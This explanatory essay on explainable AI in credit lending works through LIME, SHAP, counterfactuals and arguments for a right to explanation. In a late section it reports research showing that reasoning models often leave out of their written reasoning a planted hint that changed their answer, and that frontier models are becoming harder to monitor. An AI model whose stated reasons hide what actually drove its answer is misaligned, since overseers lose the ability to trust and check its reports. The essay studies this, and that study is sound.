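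The comparison with judges also overlooks a difference that favours XAI. A lender that has kept its model can rerun it with one fact changed, whereas nobody can rerun a judge's deliberations, so the parties can examine only the judge's stated reasons. If Ana's score stays at 0.62 when the lender removes the missed payment, a letter that calls the missed payment decisive is wrong, however persuasive it is. An auditor could use causal explanations to catch such rationalisations even if borrowers never read the explanations.

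### Three refusals

Suppose two lenders buy the same ensemble, use the same threshold of 0.74 and both refuse Ana. Both refusal letters cite her utilisation, short history and missed payment, and both accurately describe what the model did. The first lender breaks even at 0.74. The second loses only 1.5 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at 0.60 and would expect to make money by lending to Ana on ordinary terms. It refuses applicants who score between 0.60 and 0.74 so that it can sell them a more expensive loan.

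Selbst and Barocas describe a similar predatory lender, which uses predictions of default to find people in underserved communities who will accept higher interest rates than they might otherwise receive. They point out that anyone can recognise the practice as predatory without looking at the model. Looking at the model would not reveal this. The two lenders have the same model, threshold and data about Ana, so any method that uses only those three things will explain both refusals in the same way. The lenders differ in why they chose 0.74, which Ana could learn only from an account of the basis.

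An explanation can also be true when the rule behind the decision is bad. Suppose the past borrowers with short histories mostly took out their loans during a recession, and the model learned to lower such applicants' scores too much. The lender would be right to tell Ana that her short history lowered her score. It could also be right that 62% of applicants with her score repay. But suppose a quarter of those applicants have short histories and 80% of them repay, while only 56% of the others do. The average is still 62%, but by the lender's own standard it should approve the applicants with short histories, including Ana. The lender could discover the mistake only by breaking down the results by length of history, and to get those results it would have to approve some of the people it now refuses.

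A rule can also predict well and still be unacceptable. Selbst and Barocas observe that a lender could use a feature because it is a proxy for race and then truthfully cite that feature in its notices, as long as it did not say why the feature was relevant.

Finally, a decision may apply a sound rule to false data, as when the missed payment in Ana's file belongs to someone else. An explanation of the specific decision is most useful in this case. Ana knows which bills she has paid, so a letter that mentions a missed payment is enough to alert her to the error.

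This works only if the false item appears in the letter. According to the US commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants, but scoring models typically use more than four features. An error in the fifth most important feature could push someone below the threshold without appearing in the letter. If the lender listed every item it used, with its source, the applicant could find the error without an explanation of the model.

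## How explanations are extracted from a model and what they miss

To tell Ana that her high utilisation, short history and missed payment counted against her, the lender has to extract those reasons from hundreds of decision trees. The usual solution is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. It needs to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly.

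Most post-hoc methods work by feeding the model altered versions of a file and recording how the score changes. Ana differs from the reference applicant in three features, so their two files can be mixed in eight ways. The lender's model scores the mixtures like this:

| Features at Ana's values | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 0.85 | Approve |
| Utilisation (U) | 0.80 | Approve |
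| History (H) | 0.83 | Approve |
| Missed payment (M) | 0.78 | Approve |
| U and H | 0.76 | Approve |
| U and M | 0.68 | Refuse |
| H and M | 0.75 | Approve |
| U, H and M (Ana) | 0.62 | Refuse |

High utilisation alone lowers the score by 0.05 and a missed payment alone lowers it by 0.07, but together they lower it by 0.17, which is 0.05 more than the sum of the two. Each method handles that extra 0.05 differently.

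### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

A complicated model may be close to linear in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file.
2. Get the black box's score for each copy.
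3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted scores.

The simple model, or local surrogate, is the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ],

where f is the black box, g is a candidate surrogate and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L is the weighted error, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², summed over the copies z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the applicant's file x grows, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

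Ana's case has only eight possible copies, so the lender can use them all. If every feature reset to the reference value halves a copy's weight, the best linear fit is

score ≈ 0.891 − 0.101U − 0.044H − 0.114M,

where each letter is 1 if the copy has Ana's value and 0 if it has the reference value. The missed payment gets the largest weight, followed by utilisation.

The surrogate gives Ana 0.63, which is nearly right. But for a file like hers with low utilisation, it gives 0.73, a refusal, while the lender's model gives 0.75 and approves. A narrower neighbourhood, with almost all the weight on Ana's file and the copies one change away from it, would correct this. The coefficients would become −0.13, −0.06 and −0.14, and the surrogate would score each of those copies correctly, but it would put the reference applicant at 0.95 instead of 0.85. The lender has to choose the neighbourhood's width,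 and Ana's explanation depends on that choice.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so non-linear, even near the case being explained, that no linear surrogate is faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result.

### Dividing the difference between two scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a feature attribution method that gives each feature a share of the output. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the 0.23 difference between the reference applicant's score and Ana's.

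Start from the reference file and switch the features to Ana's values one at a time, charging each feature with the change in the score when its turn comes. The charge depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. For a feature i in a set of features F, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score with only the features in S at Ana's values.

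Three features can be arranged in six orders. Utilisation comes first in two of them and lowers the score by 0.05 each time. It lowers the score by 0.07 when it comes second after history, by 0.10 when it comes second after the missed payment, and by 0.13 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average change is −0.53/6, or −0.088. The same calculation gives −0.038 for history and −0.103 for the missed payment, and the three shares add up to −0.23.

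Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that add up one share per feature, only this one has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the shares and the starting value add up to the model's score.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the input gets no share.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

Ana can't use any of these properties to work out what would happen if one item changed. If she adds the missed payment's 0.103 back to her 0.62, she gets 0.723 and concludes that she would have failed even without it. But the model's actual score for her file without the missed payment is 0.76. Removing it raises her score by 0.14 because a missed payment also makes high utilisation more damaging, and the Shapley formula assigns part of that joint damage to utilisation.

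In real applications, the starting point is usually the model's average prediction for a background group, not the score of one reference applicant. A model with 15 features has 32,768 subsets of features, so software often estimates the shares from a sample of them, commonly assuming that the features are independent. With that assumption, it may score applicants who could not exist, such as someone with a two-year credit history and a fifteen-year-old account.

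### Searching for the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, they look for a file x′ that is as close as possible to the real file x but gets the desired score y′:

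argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance from the real file. The search repeats with larger and larger λ until the score is close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest adding up the change in each feature divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it typically varies between people:

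d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

They ran the search on neural networks, whose scores change smoothly. A tree ensemble's score changes in steps, so Ana's lender would need a different search procedure. With eight files, though, it can just read the table. Resetting her utilisation gives 0.75 and resetting the missed payment gives 0.76, so either change reverses the refusal. Resetting her history gives 0.68, which does not reverse it.

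The missed payment has the largest Shapley value, yet Ana cannot undo it. She can pay down her balances. A letter that ranked the reasons by size would put first an item she has no power over, and nothing in the ranking would tell her that lower utilisation was enough. (Whether the counterfactual would also help her get the refusal overturned is a separate question.)

A lender that sends only the nearest counterfactual has to choose how to measure distance. The suggested formula divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). If the MAD for utilisation is 20 percentage points, changing Ana's utilisation from 85% to 25% is a distance of 3. The formula can't be used for missed payments if more than half of all borrowers have none, because the MAD is then zero, so the lender must choose another scale. Dividing by 0.5 puts the missed payment at a distance of 2, which makes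 it the nearest change. If the lender divides by 0.25 instead, the distance is 4 and utilisation is the nearest change.

Wachter and colleagues found a similar sensitivity with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With an ordinary squared distance and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search returned a counterfactual that raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the distance they recommend, the search changed only exam scores and, for black students, race. The changes to race showed that the model's predictions depended on it. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

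Their method also changes one feature while holding the others constant, which people often cannot do. If Ana pays off her cards with a new loan, her file will show a new account as well as lower utilisation. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because they think an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and to explain to the public.

### The choice of reference case

Attributions depend on whom the lender compares Ana with. These are the Shapley values for three different reference applicants, all of whom would get the loan:

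| Reference applicant | Score | U | H | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, long history, no missed payment | 0.85 | −0.088 | −0.038 | −0.103 |
| Low utilisation, long history, missed payment | 0.78 | −0.115 | −0.045 | 0 |
| Low utilisation, short history, missed payment | 0.75 | −0.130 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so a lender could name the missed payment as the main reason, or leave it out, without changing the model. To interpret the shares, Ana needs to know which reference applicant the lender used and why.

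Explanation methods can also disagree with each other. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) reports that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a way to test explanation methods. They argue that an accurate account of how a model uses its features should contain enough information to reconstruct the model's scores. They add up the effects that each method reports and check how closely the total matches the model's scores on new data. Across 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets, the best method depended on whether the features were related. SHAP ranked first on real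 data with related features, but with independent features it did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. They also damaged some explanations on purpose and found that some established quality measures rated the damaged versions higher.

Credit features are usually related, which favours SHAP in this test. However, the test measures how well an explanation reproduces scores across many people. Ana's example shows that an attribution can add up perfectly and still mislead one person about the effect of one change.

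### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem. Their theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A *complete* method gives features shares that add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a *linear* method gives each feature a share that depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties.

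Consider a user who wants to know whether a small increase in some feature would raise or lower the score, and who has only the attribution to go on. Call the worst-case chance of correctly recognising one behaviour the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of correctly recognising the other the specificity. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who tosses a coin and ignores the model scores 0.5 on both, which already meets this limit. The proof shows that a model can combine any share with any behaviour near the applicant. This is possible because the share also depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant, around the baseline, and changing that behaviour can produce any share without affecting how the model behaves near the applicant.

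The old scoring system that gave points for time at an address is a small example. If the reference applicant has 39 points for residence and the refused applicant has 30, a complete and linear method gives residence a share of −9. This suggests that staying longer would help, but as time at the address increases, the points fall before they rise.

The theorem concerns worst cases and applies only to classes of models at least as flexible as a moderately sized neural network. Attributions can be reliable for linear models, and the proof does not directly cover tree ensembles, whose scores change in steps. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data, moving features by up to 10% of their range and comparing the results with what the attributions implied. SHAP performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the immediate neighbourhood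 of an input, including LIME, could do better.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to individual features fails even for very simple functions when a single group of features is correlated. It recommends giving shares to groups instead. If Ana's utilisation and missed payment form one group, the Shapley calculation gives the pair −0.19 and her history −0.04, without having to divide the interaction within the pair.

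Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then querying the model many times to answer it. The lender used this method to find out that lower utilisation would have been enough for Ana. The method works for any model the lender can run, but the lender has to know the question in advance.

### Manipulation and the EU AI Act

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants while both methods produce innocuous explanations for it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude from this and other work that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model treats groups fairly. They also cite evidence that explanations are systematically less accurate for demographic minorities. Wachter and colleagues had already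 suggested that statistics on many decisions reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

Despite these problems, companies have to choose a method. To help them, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, turned the Act's provisions into technical requirements and rated ten methods against them. For explanations to people affected by a decision, they require faithfulness, stability under small changes, and brevity. SHAP scored highest, with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68. LIME did badly, partly because its random sampling can give the same applicant different explanations on different runs. The counterfactual search method they rated also got the lowest mark for stability.

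The ranking is weaker evidence than its precise scores might suggest. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the three researchers then revised them using the literature. They say that the scores do not prove legal compliance. They gave SHAP the maximum score for never leaving out a feature that matters. That score is hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, or with the table of reference applicants, where the missed payment gets a share of zero although removing it would reverse Ana's refusal.

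### Using a model that needs no explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should not rely on explanations of black box models. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box. Every explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a reader cannot tell which.

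An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that race could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS does not use it, because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

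The argument that explanations must be wrong works well against surrogates, and the LIME surrogate above did get one of Ana's decisions wrong. It works less well against counterfactuals, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The statement "With low utilisation you would have scored 0.75" is exactly true of the lender's model, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

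Rudin also criticizes black-box models themselves. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, nearly three quarters of the forms will contain at least one error. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. Rudin thinks black boxes survive partly because companies can charge for a secret formula but would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can read.

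An interpretable model can also handle Ana's case. The points below follow the convention that losing 20 points halves the odds of repayment. Applicants start from zero, and the lender refuses anyone who loses 20 or more.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| High utilisation | −10 |
| Short history | −4 |
| Recent missed payment | −14 |
| High utilisation and short history | −2 further |
| High utilisation and missed payment | −5 further |
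| Short history and missed payment | −1 further |

Ana loses 36 points, which is over the limit of 20. She would lose only 19 with low utilisation or 16 without the missed payment, and either would get her the loan. The table makes the same decision as the tree ensemble in all eight cases, and Ana can use it to check any change. It shows her the rule itself, which the post-hoc methods do not. She would still need to ask what evidence supports the points and why the limit is 20.

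Real models are harder to replace because they have more features and each feature takes many values. Fifteen features form 105 pairs, and a table that long is no longer easy to read.

### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict. When the data consist of meaningful features, as credit files do, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, Rudin found that the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more from understanding the results, which led it to correct errors in the data.

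The credit literature is less favourable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles consistently gained three to five points on AUC, a ranking measure. A gain of four points means that, out of 100 pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the model ranks about four more pairs correctly. That difference would matter to a large lender. But the same paper reports that logistic regression is still the default in regulated consumer lending, so many lenders already accept less accurate ranking.

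Newer results are mixed on whether interpretable models can match black boxes. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, and built an interpretable model with a small subset of the features that performed about as well as a black box with all of them. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model, including logistic regression and a modern interpretable method, on 51 datasets. The strongest performers were boosted trees, neural networks and, on the smaller datasets, large pretrained models. But the leaderboard ranks models by how often they beat the others, so a model that always loses by a small margin would rank very low.

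Interpretable methods have improved too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes such as loan default, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did little to predict which method would do best. This suggests that a lender should try several interpretable methods before concluding that none is good enough. The study did not include black-box models, so it cannot settle the dispute with Rudin.

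A model can also have an interpretable form but be unreadable in practice. Generalised additive models fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results, and some also fit a surface for each important pair of features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or compare them with what they know. Koike restricted each surface to a simple smooth hill. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow.

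For lending, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Rudin's. Interpretable models sometimes match black boxes and sometimes fall a few points short, and a lender can find out which by building both on its own data. If the gap is negligible, the lender has little reason to prefer a black box with an imperfect explanation, but if it is four points, the lender must weigh the black box's better predictions against a rule that applicants and regulators can check.

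### Language models that state their own reasons

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) objects that Rudin's advice comes from a time when organisations could still choose an interpretable model. Leonelli argues that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree in work that depends on reading and writing text. This is a good objection for a benefits office that has to assess letters and medical reports, but a weaker one for Ana's lender, which can predict repayment from a table of numbers.

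A lender using a language model can ask it for its reasons instead of using the methods above. But the model generates its answer in the same way as any other text, so even a fluent answer may not reflect the actual basis for the decision, as Rystrøm and colleagues warned.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint. Both models date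 from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

As with any other model, a lender can check a stated reason by removing the fact it cites and running the model again. The lender should repeat the test many times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. The test only covers reasons that somebody has thought of, so it would not have uncovered the professor's remark unless the lender already suspected it.

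Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract a fixed list of variables from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would then produce the decision. People could inspect the network before anyone used it and challenge particular links. Leonelli describes the step from text to variables as unsolved. If the language model attributed another customer's missed payment to Ana, the network's steps would be visible but based on false information. Ana would at least have a short list of facts to check, which she would not get if the language model made the decision directly from her file.

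## Whether people are owed an explanation

Ana's lender could tell her a good deal about her refusal, either with a post-hoc method or by switching to a points table, but that does not mean it has to. Wanting an explanation does not entitle her to one, just as wanting a lower interest rate does not entitle her to that. The argument for XAI therefore includes the premise that deployers owe people an account of a decision's basis. Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have paid much less attention to why algorithmic decisions should be explainable than to what explanations are and how to build them into AI systems.

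### Planning ahead and speaking up

An influential argument for a right to explanation comes from Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and argues that this one passes three tests:

1. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy, and opaque institutions threaten it.
2. Explanations are necessary to protect that interest, because they protect it better than the alternatives do.
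3. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.

Informed self-advocacy is a group of abilities that people need: to tell decision-makers what matters to them while the rules are still open, to plan so that they meet the rules, and to get mistakes corrected afterwards. Planning depends on correction, because there is little point in spending two years building up a credit history if a stranger's missed payment, recorded by mistake, can undo the work and nobody will fix the file.

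Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation to institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In these, some people make rules for others who cannot reasonably stay away, because the institution can coerce them or controls something they need. Lending qualifies where people need credit to carry out their plans. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C., used a complex proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers, some of whom lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why. The right applies to opaque bureaucracies as much as to algorithms, and another of her examples is Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero never learns the charge against him.

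Vredenburgh's second premise faces the objection that people can defend themselves with evidence alone. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several service jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father filed a discrimination complaint without ever seeing an explanation. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have known what the score meant or that they could object to it. Someone who loses a job offer because of a credit score is also unlikely to know that employers use the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign.

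She would therefore entitle people to both a *normative* explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it, and a *causal* explanation, which states the rule and what generally helps people satisfy it. Ana's causal explanation would describe what makes borrowers more likely to repay, not what made the model produce 0.62, so it would come from social science rather than from counterfactuals or feature attributions. It would also encourage applicants to become better borrowers rather than just look like them.

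The third premise is difficult because an explanation simple enough to understand may be too crude to use, while tailoring an accurate one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a high-level description of the rules and free access to experts who help them apply it. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows that a general description can be enough to challenge a decision. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned $26,000 from six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six, the system would calculate an income of $1,000 for every fortnight and flag an overpayment for the months they were out of work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken debts without knowing anything more about their own notices.

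If a model is complex, the high-level description of it may have to come from XAI, such as a simpler model that imitates it. Vredenburgh regards such techniques as possible and cheap. But Ana would have wrongly concluded from the LIME surrogate for her lender's model that lower utilisation was not enough to get the loan, and Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful. The third premise therefore depends on how faithfully the description represents the model.

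When nobody can describe a system accurately, she makes the requirement depend on what the system distributes. If it distributes harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, the right rules out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to meet its rules. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that all applicants are equally well placed. She suggests that US law treats credit as an entitlement. On that view, a lender that could not describe its ensemble accurately would have to replace it with something like the points table.

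Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, focuses on the ability to plan. In this account, a system is opaque to people to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its results. Knowing a cause means knowing what would change the result, so opacity keeps people from seeing ways to affect the system's decisions. When those decisions can change someone's life, that person loses some of their autonomy, by which Vaassen means the ability to shape their life according to their own goals.

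Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. It is fair, no committee or rival system chooses better candidates, the public trusts it, and rejected applicants can have another system review their case. Yet a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, go on an exchange or stay in the student union. The student needs this information years before applying, so an explanation in a rejection letter would come too late. Vaassen asks only for patterns that are reliable enough to plan around, not for details such as the slight advantage that a Twitter handle without numerals gives a few very unusual applicants.

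GOV-1 shows that the missing information is valuable, but not that the government owes it to the student. People's plans depend on many things that others may keep to themselves, such as whether a rival intends to apply for the same job. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) makes the general point that establishing a right to something requires justifying the burden of providing it, as well as showing that it is good to have. Vredenburgh's conditions supply that justification here, because people cannot easily avoid a government that controls all the jobs of a certain kind, and publishing what it looks for would be only a modest burden.

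The information can help even people who cannot change the result. Taylor gives the example of a health insurer that rejects a request because of a pre-existing condition. The patient cannot remove the condition but can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. Ana cannot undo a missed payment either, but if she knows it counted against her, she can look for a lender that gives it less weight.

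### Consent that continues after the application

When Ana applied, she probably ticked a box that allowed the lender to process her data. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a right to explanation on what that kind of consent involves. They have two premises:

1. Consent to algorithmic processing is incomplete unless the company also assures people that they can trust it.
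2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is unique in helping to provide that assurance.

Informed consent normally requires explaining beforehand what will happen. A company that uses machine learning can give only a general explanation, because it does not yet know which data will matter or what the model will infer from them. Medicine has a similar problem. A patient who agrees to surgery cannot know what research someone may later want to do on the removed tissue, so Kim and Routledge think the patient should keep a veto. They conclude that asking for consent is partly like making a promise, because the company invites people to rely on it to follow the rules in situations neither side can foresee.

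Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. The first allows people whom the company has harmed or wronged to demand a *remedial* explanation, which identifies what went wrong and who must put it right. In 2019, Jamie Hansson received an Apple Card credit limit one twentieth the size of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge say she was entitled to know which features produced the difference, and that a genuine apology includes such an explanation.

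Even people who have suffered no harm may demand an *updating* explanation of how the company has used their data. They need it partly to find out whether the company has wronged them and partly because reasonable trust should change with the evidence. This right covers people the other arguments leave out. The past borrowers whose records trained the model could ask how the lender used those records, even if the model never scored the borrowers themselves. Kim and Routledge make the same case for people who click on pictures of traffic lights to prove they are human and may be helping to train military drones by doing so.

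The second premise is weaker, because an independent audit could also show that a company takes its commitments seriously. Kim and Routledge call readiness to explain a fitting sign of commitment, "although perhaps not exhaustive", which leaves room for other signs. They also accept that the right loses much of its basis wherever a company can justifiably act without consent. If a lender could justifiably check Ana's credit file without her consent, it would owe her much less under this argument, although the refusal would affect her just as much.

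### Legitimate power and proper consideration

Another argument starts from the power that these systems give to the organisations that run them. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls algorithmic systems "automatic authorities" when they substantially determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. According to Taylor, Lazar holds that such power must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that the people who authorise it must be able to determine that its use is legitimate and has proper authority. If they need explanations to do that, whoever holds the power owes them explanations.

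In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls opacity itself "a legitimacy defect". Abiri uses legitimacy in the sociological sense of a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is used rightfully. People who cannot tell why a system acted have no good grounds for that belief, so even accurate decisions look arbitrary to them. Abiri cites Tom Tyler's research, in which people were more willing to accept unfavourable decisions when authorities gave explanations they could understand. Abiri also notes that users questioned social media companies' right to set the rules for speech, even though the companies had given far more people the means to publish.

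The two meanings of legitimacy support different duties. Lazar requires that people be able to *determine* whether the lender's power is legitimate, so the explanation has to be true. If people only had to *believe* that it is, a reassuring falsehood would work as well until someone discovered it. Abiri wants explanations that help people judge whether decisions are properly grounded. That is a better standard, but it does not follow from the sociological definition alone.

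How much power an ordinary lender has is also debatable. Fifty lenders that rely on the same score have a great deal of power over Ana together, even though each has little on its own. Abiri argues that private companies can exercise public power, but does not require them to explain every output. Where individual explanations are not feasible, a company could publish principles that state what the system is for and what it will not do, send short letters about decisions with serious consequences, and offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

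In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties concern evidence, including how accurate the system is, whether it ignores available evidence and whether it relies on morally inadmissible evidence. Others are practical and concern matters such as the rule that turns a prediction into a decision. Ana's lender might violate a duty about evidence if it ignored a letter from her bank admitting that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. It might violate a practical duty if it set the threshold of 0.74 without giving any weight to the harm a wrongful refusal does to an applicant.

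This argument supports XAI less directly than the others. A lender could consider Ana's application properly and tell her nothing, or fail to consider it properly and explain that failure in detail. But the lender could hardly be confident that it had considered her properly without knowing what its model relied on. The duty therefore gives the lender a reason to understand its own system more directly than it gives Ana a claim to an explanation. Grant and colleagues regard violations of the duty as a weighty reason against using opaque systems, though other considerations might outweigh it.

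### Whether deployers can supply what people want

Most of these arguments assume that deployers can give the explanations people need, but Taylor disputes this. A useful explanation should at least identify a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. Taylor doubts that anyone can reliably extract difference-makers from complex systems. Even if someone could, difference-makers may not be enough. A mortgage applicant who learns that a short loan history made the difference may want to know why it did. The lender might use loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it is correlated with wealth, which is harder to defend. The applicant is asking for a reason. Taylor compares asking an automated system for one to asking a cloud to explain why it rained, because the system has no reasons to give.

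Ana's lender can answer part of this objection by rerunning its model, which would show that either low utilisation or a clean payment record would have reversed her refusal. The task is much harder with thousands of features, and Vaassen thinks explanation methods should be tested separately in each setting where they will be used. The lender's staff presumably had reasons for choosing to predict repayment and to refuse everyone below 0.74. Taylor accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy" in this way but replies that companies usually keep them secret. That secrecy is a poor objection to a duty of disclosure, because the duty would require companies to end it.

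Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist judicial policies, people have enough grounds to act without knowing how it reached its decisions. Taylor models this approach on Kate Manne's theory of misogyny, which focuses on what women experience rather than what misogynists think.

Outcomes are often the better guide to whether a system treats groups fairly, as with the model that scored short histories too low. But GOV-1 would pass any outcome test and still leave students unable to plan. And Ana could not learn from repayment figures that her file contained someone else's missed payment. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve each purpose people want explanations for.

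### Whether a general right is necessary

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) dispute that explanations are necessary. They argue that a right to them is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

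They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in public policy. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes the underlying worry that the right would require far more transparency than service industries, public policy and even the best scientific practice normally provide. Taylor expects it to require overhauling industries from banking to medicine. This objection is to the premise about cost, though Taylor adds that difficulty alone does not defeat a right and only means the case for it must be very strong.

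Vredenburgh answers the complaint about cost by noting that several legal systems already require explanations. US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and UK employers must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. The right she defends covers decisions by human bureaucracies as well as automated ones.

The rarity of errors is a weak objection to sending people automated letters, but a serious one to giving everyone expert help. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, and 1% of the refusals rest on an error that only the applicant could recognise. Nobody knows in advance who those 1,000 people are, so the lender has to explain every refusal. If an automated letter costs $1, the lender spends $100 for each error found, assuming that all 1,000 applicants notice. If every refused applicant instead gets an hour with an expert who costs $100, the lender spends $10,000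 for each error found.

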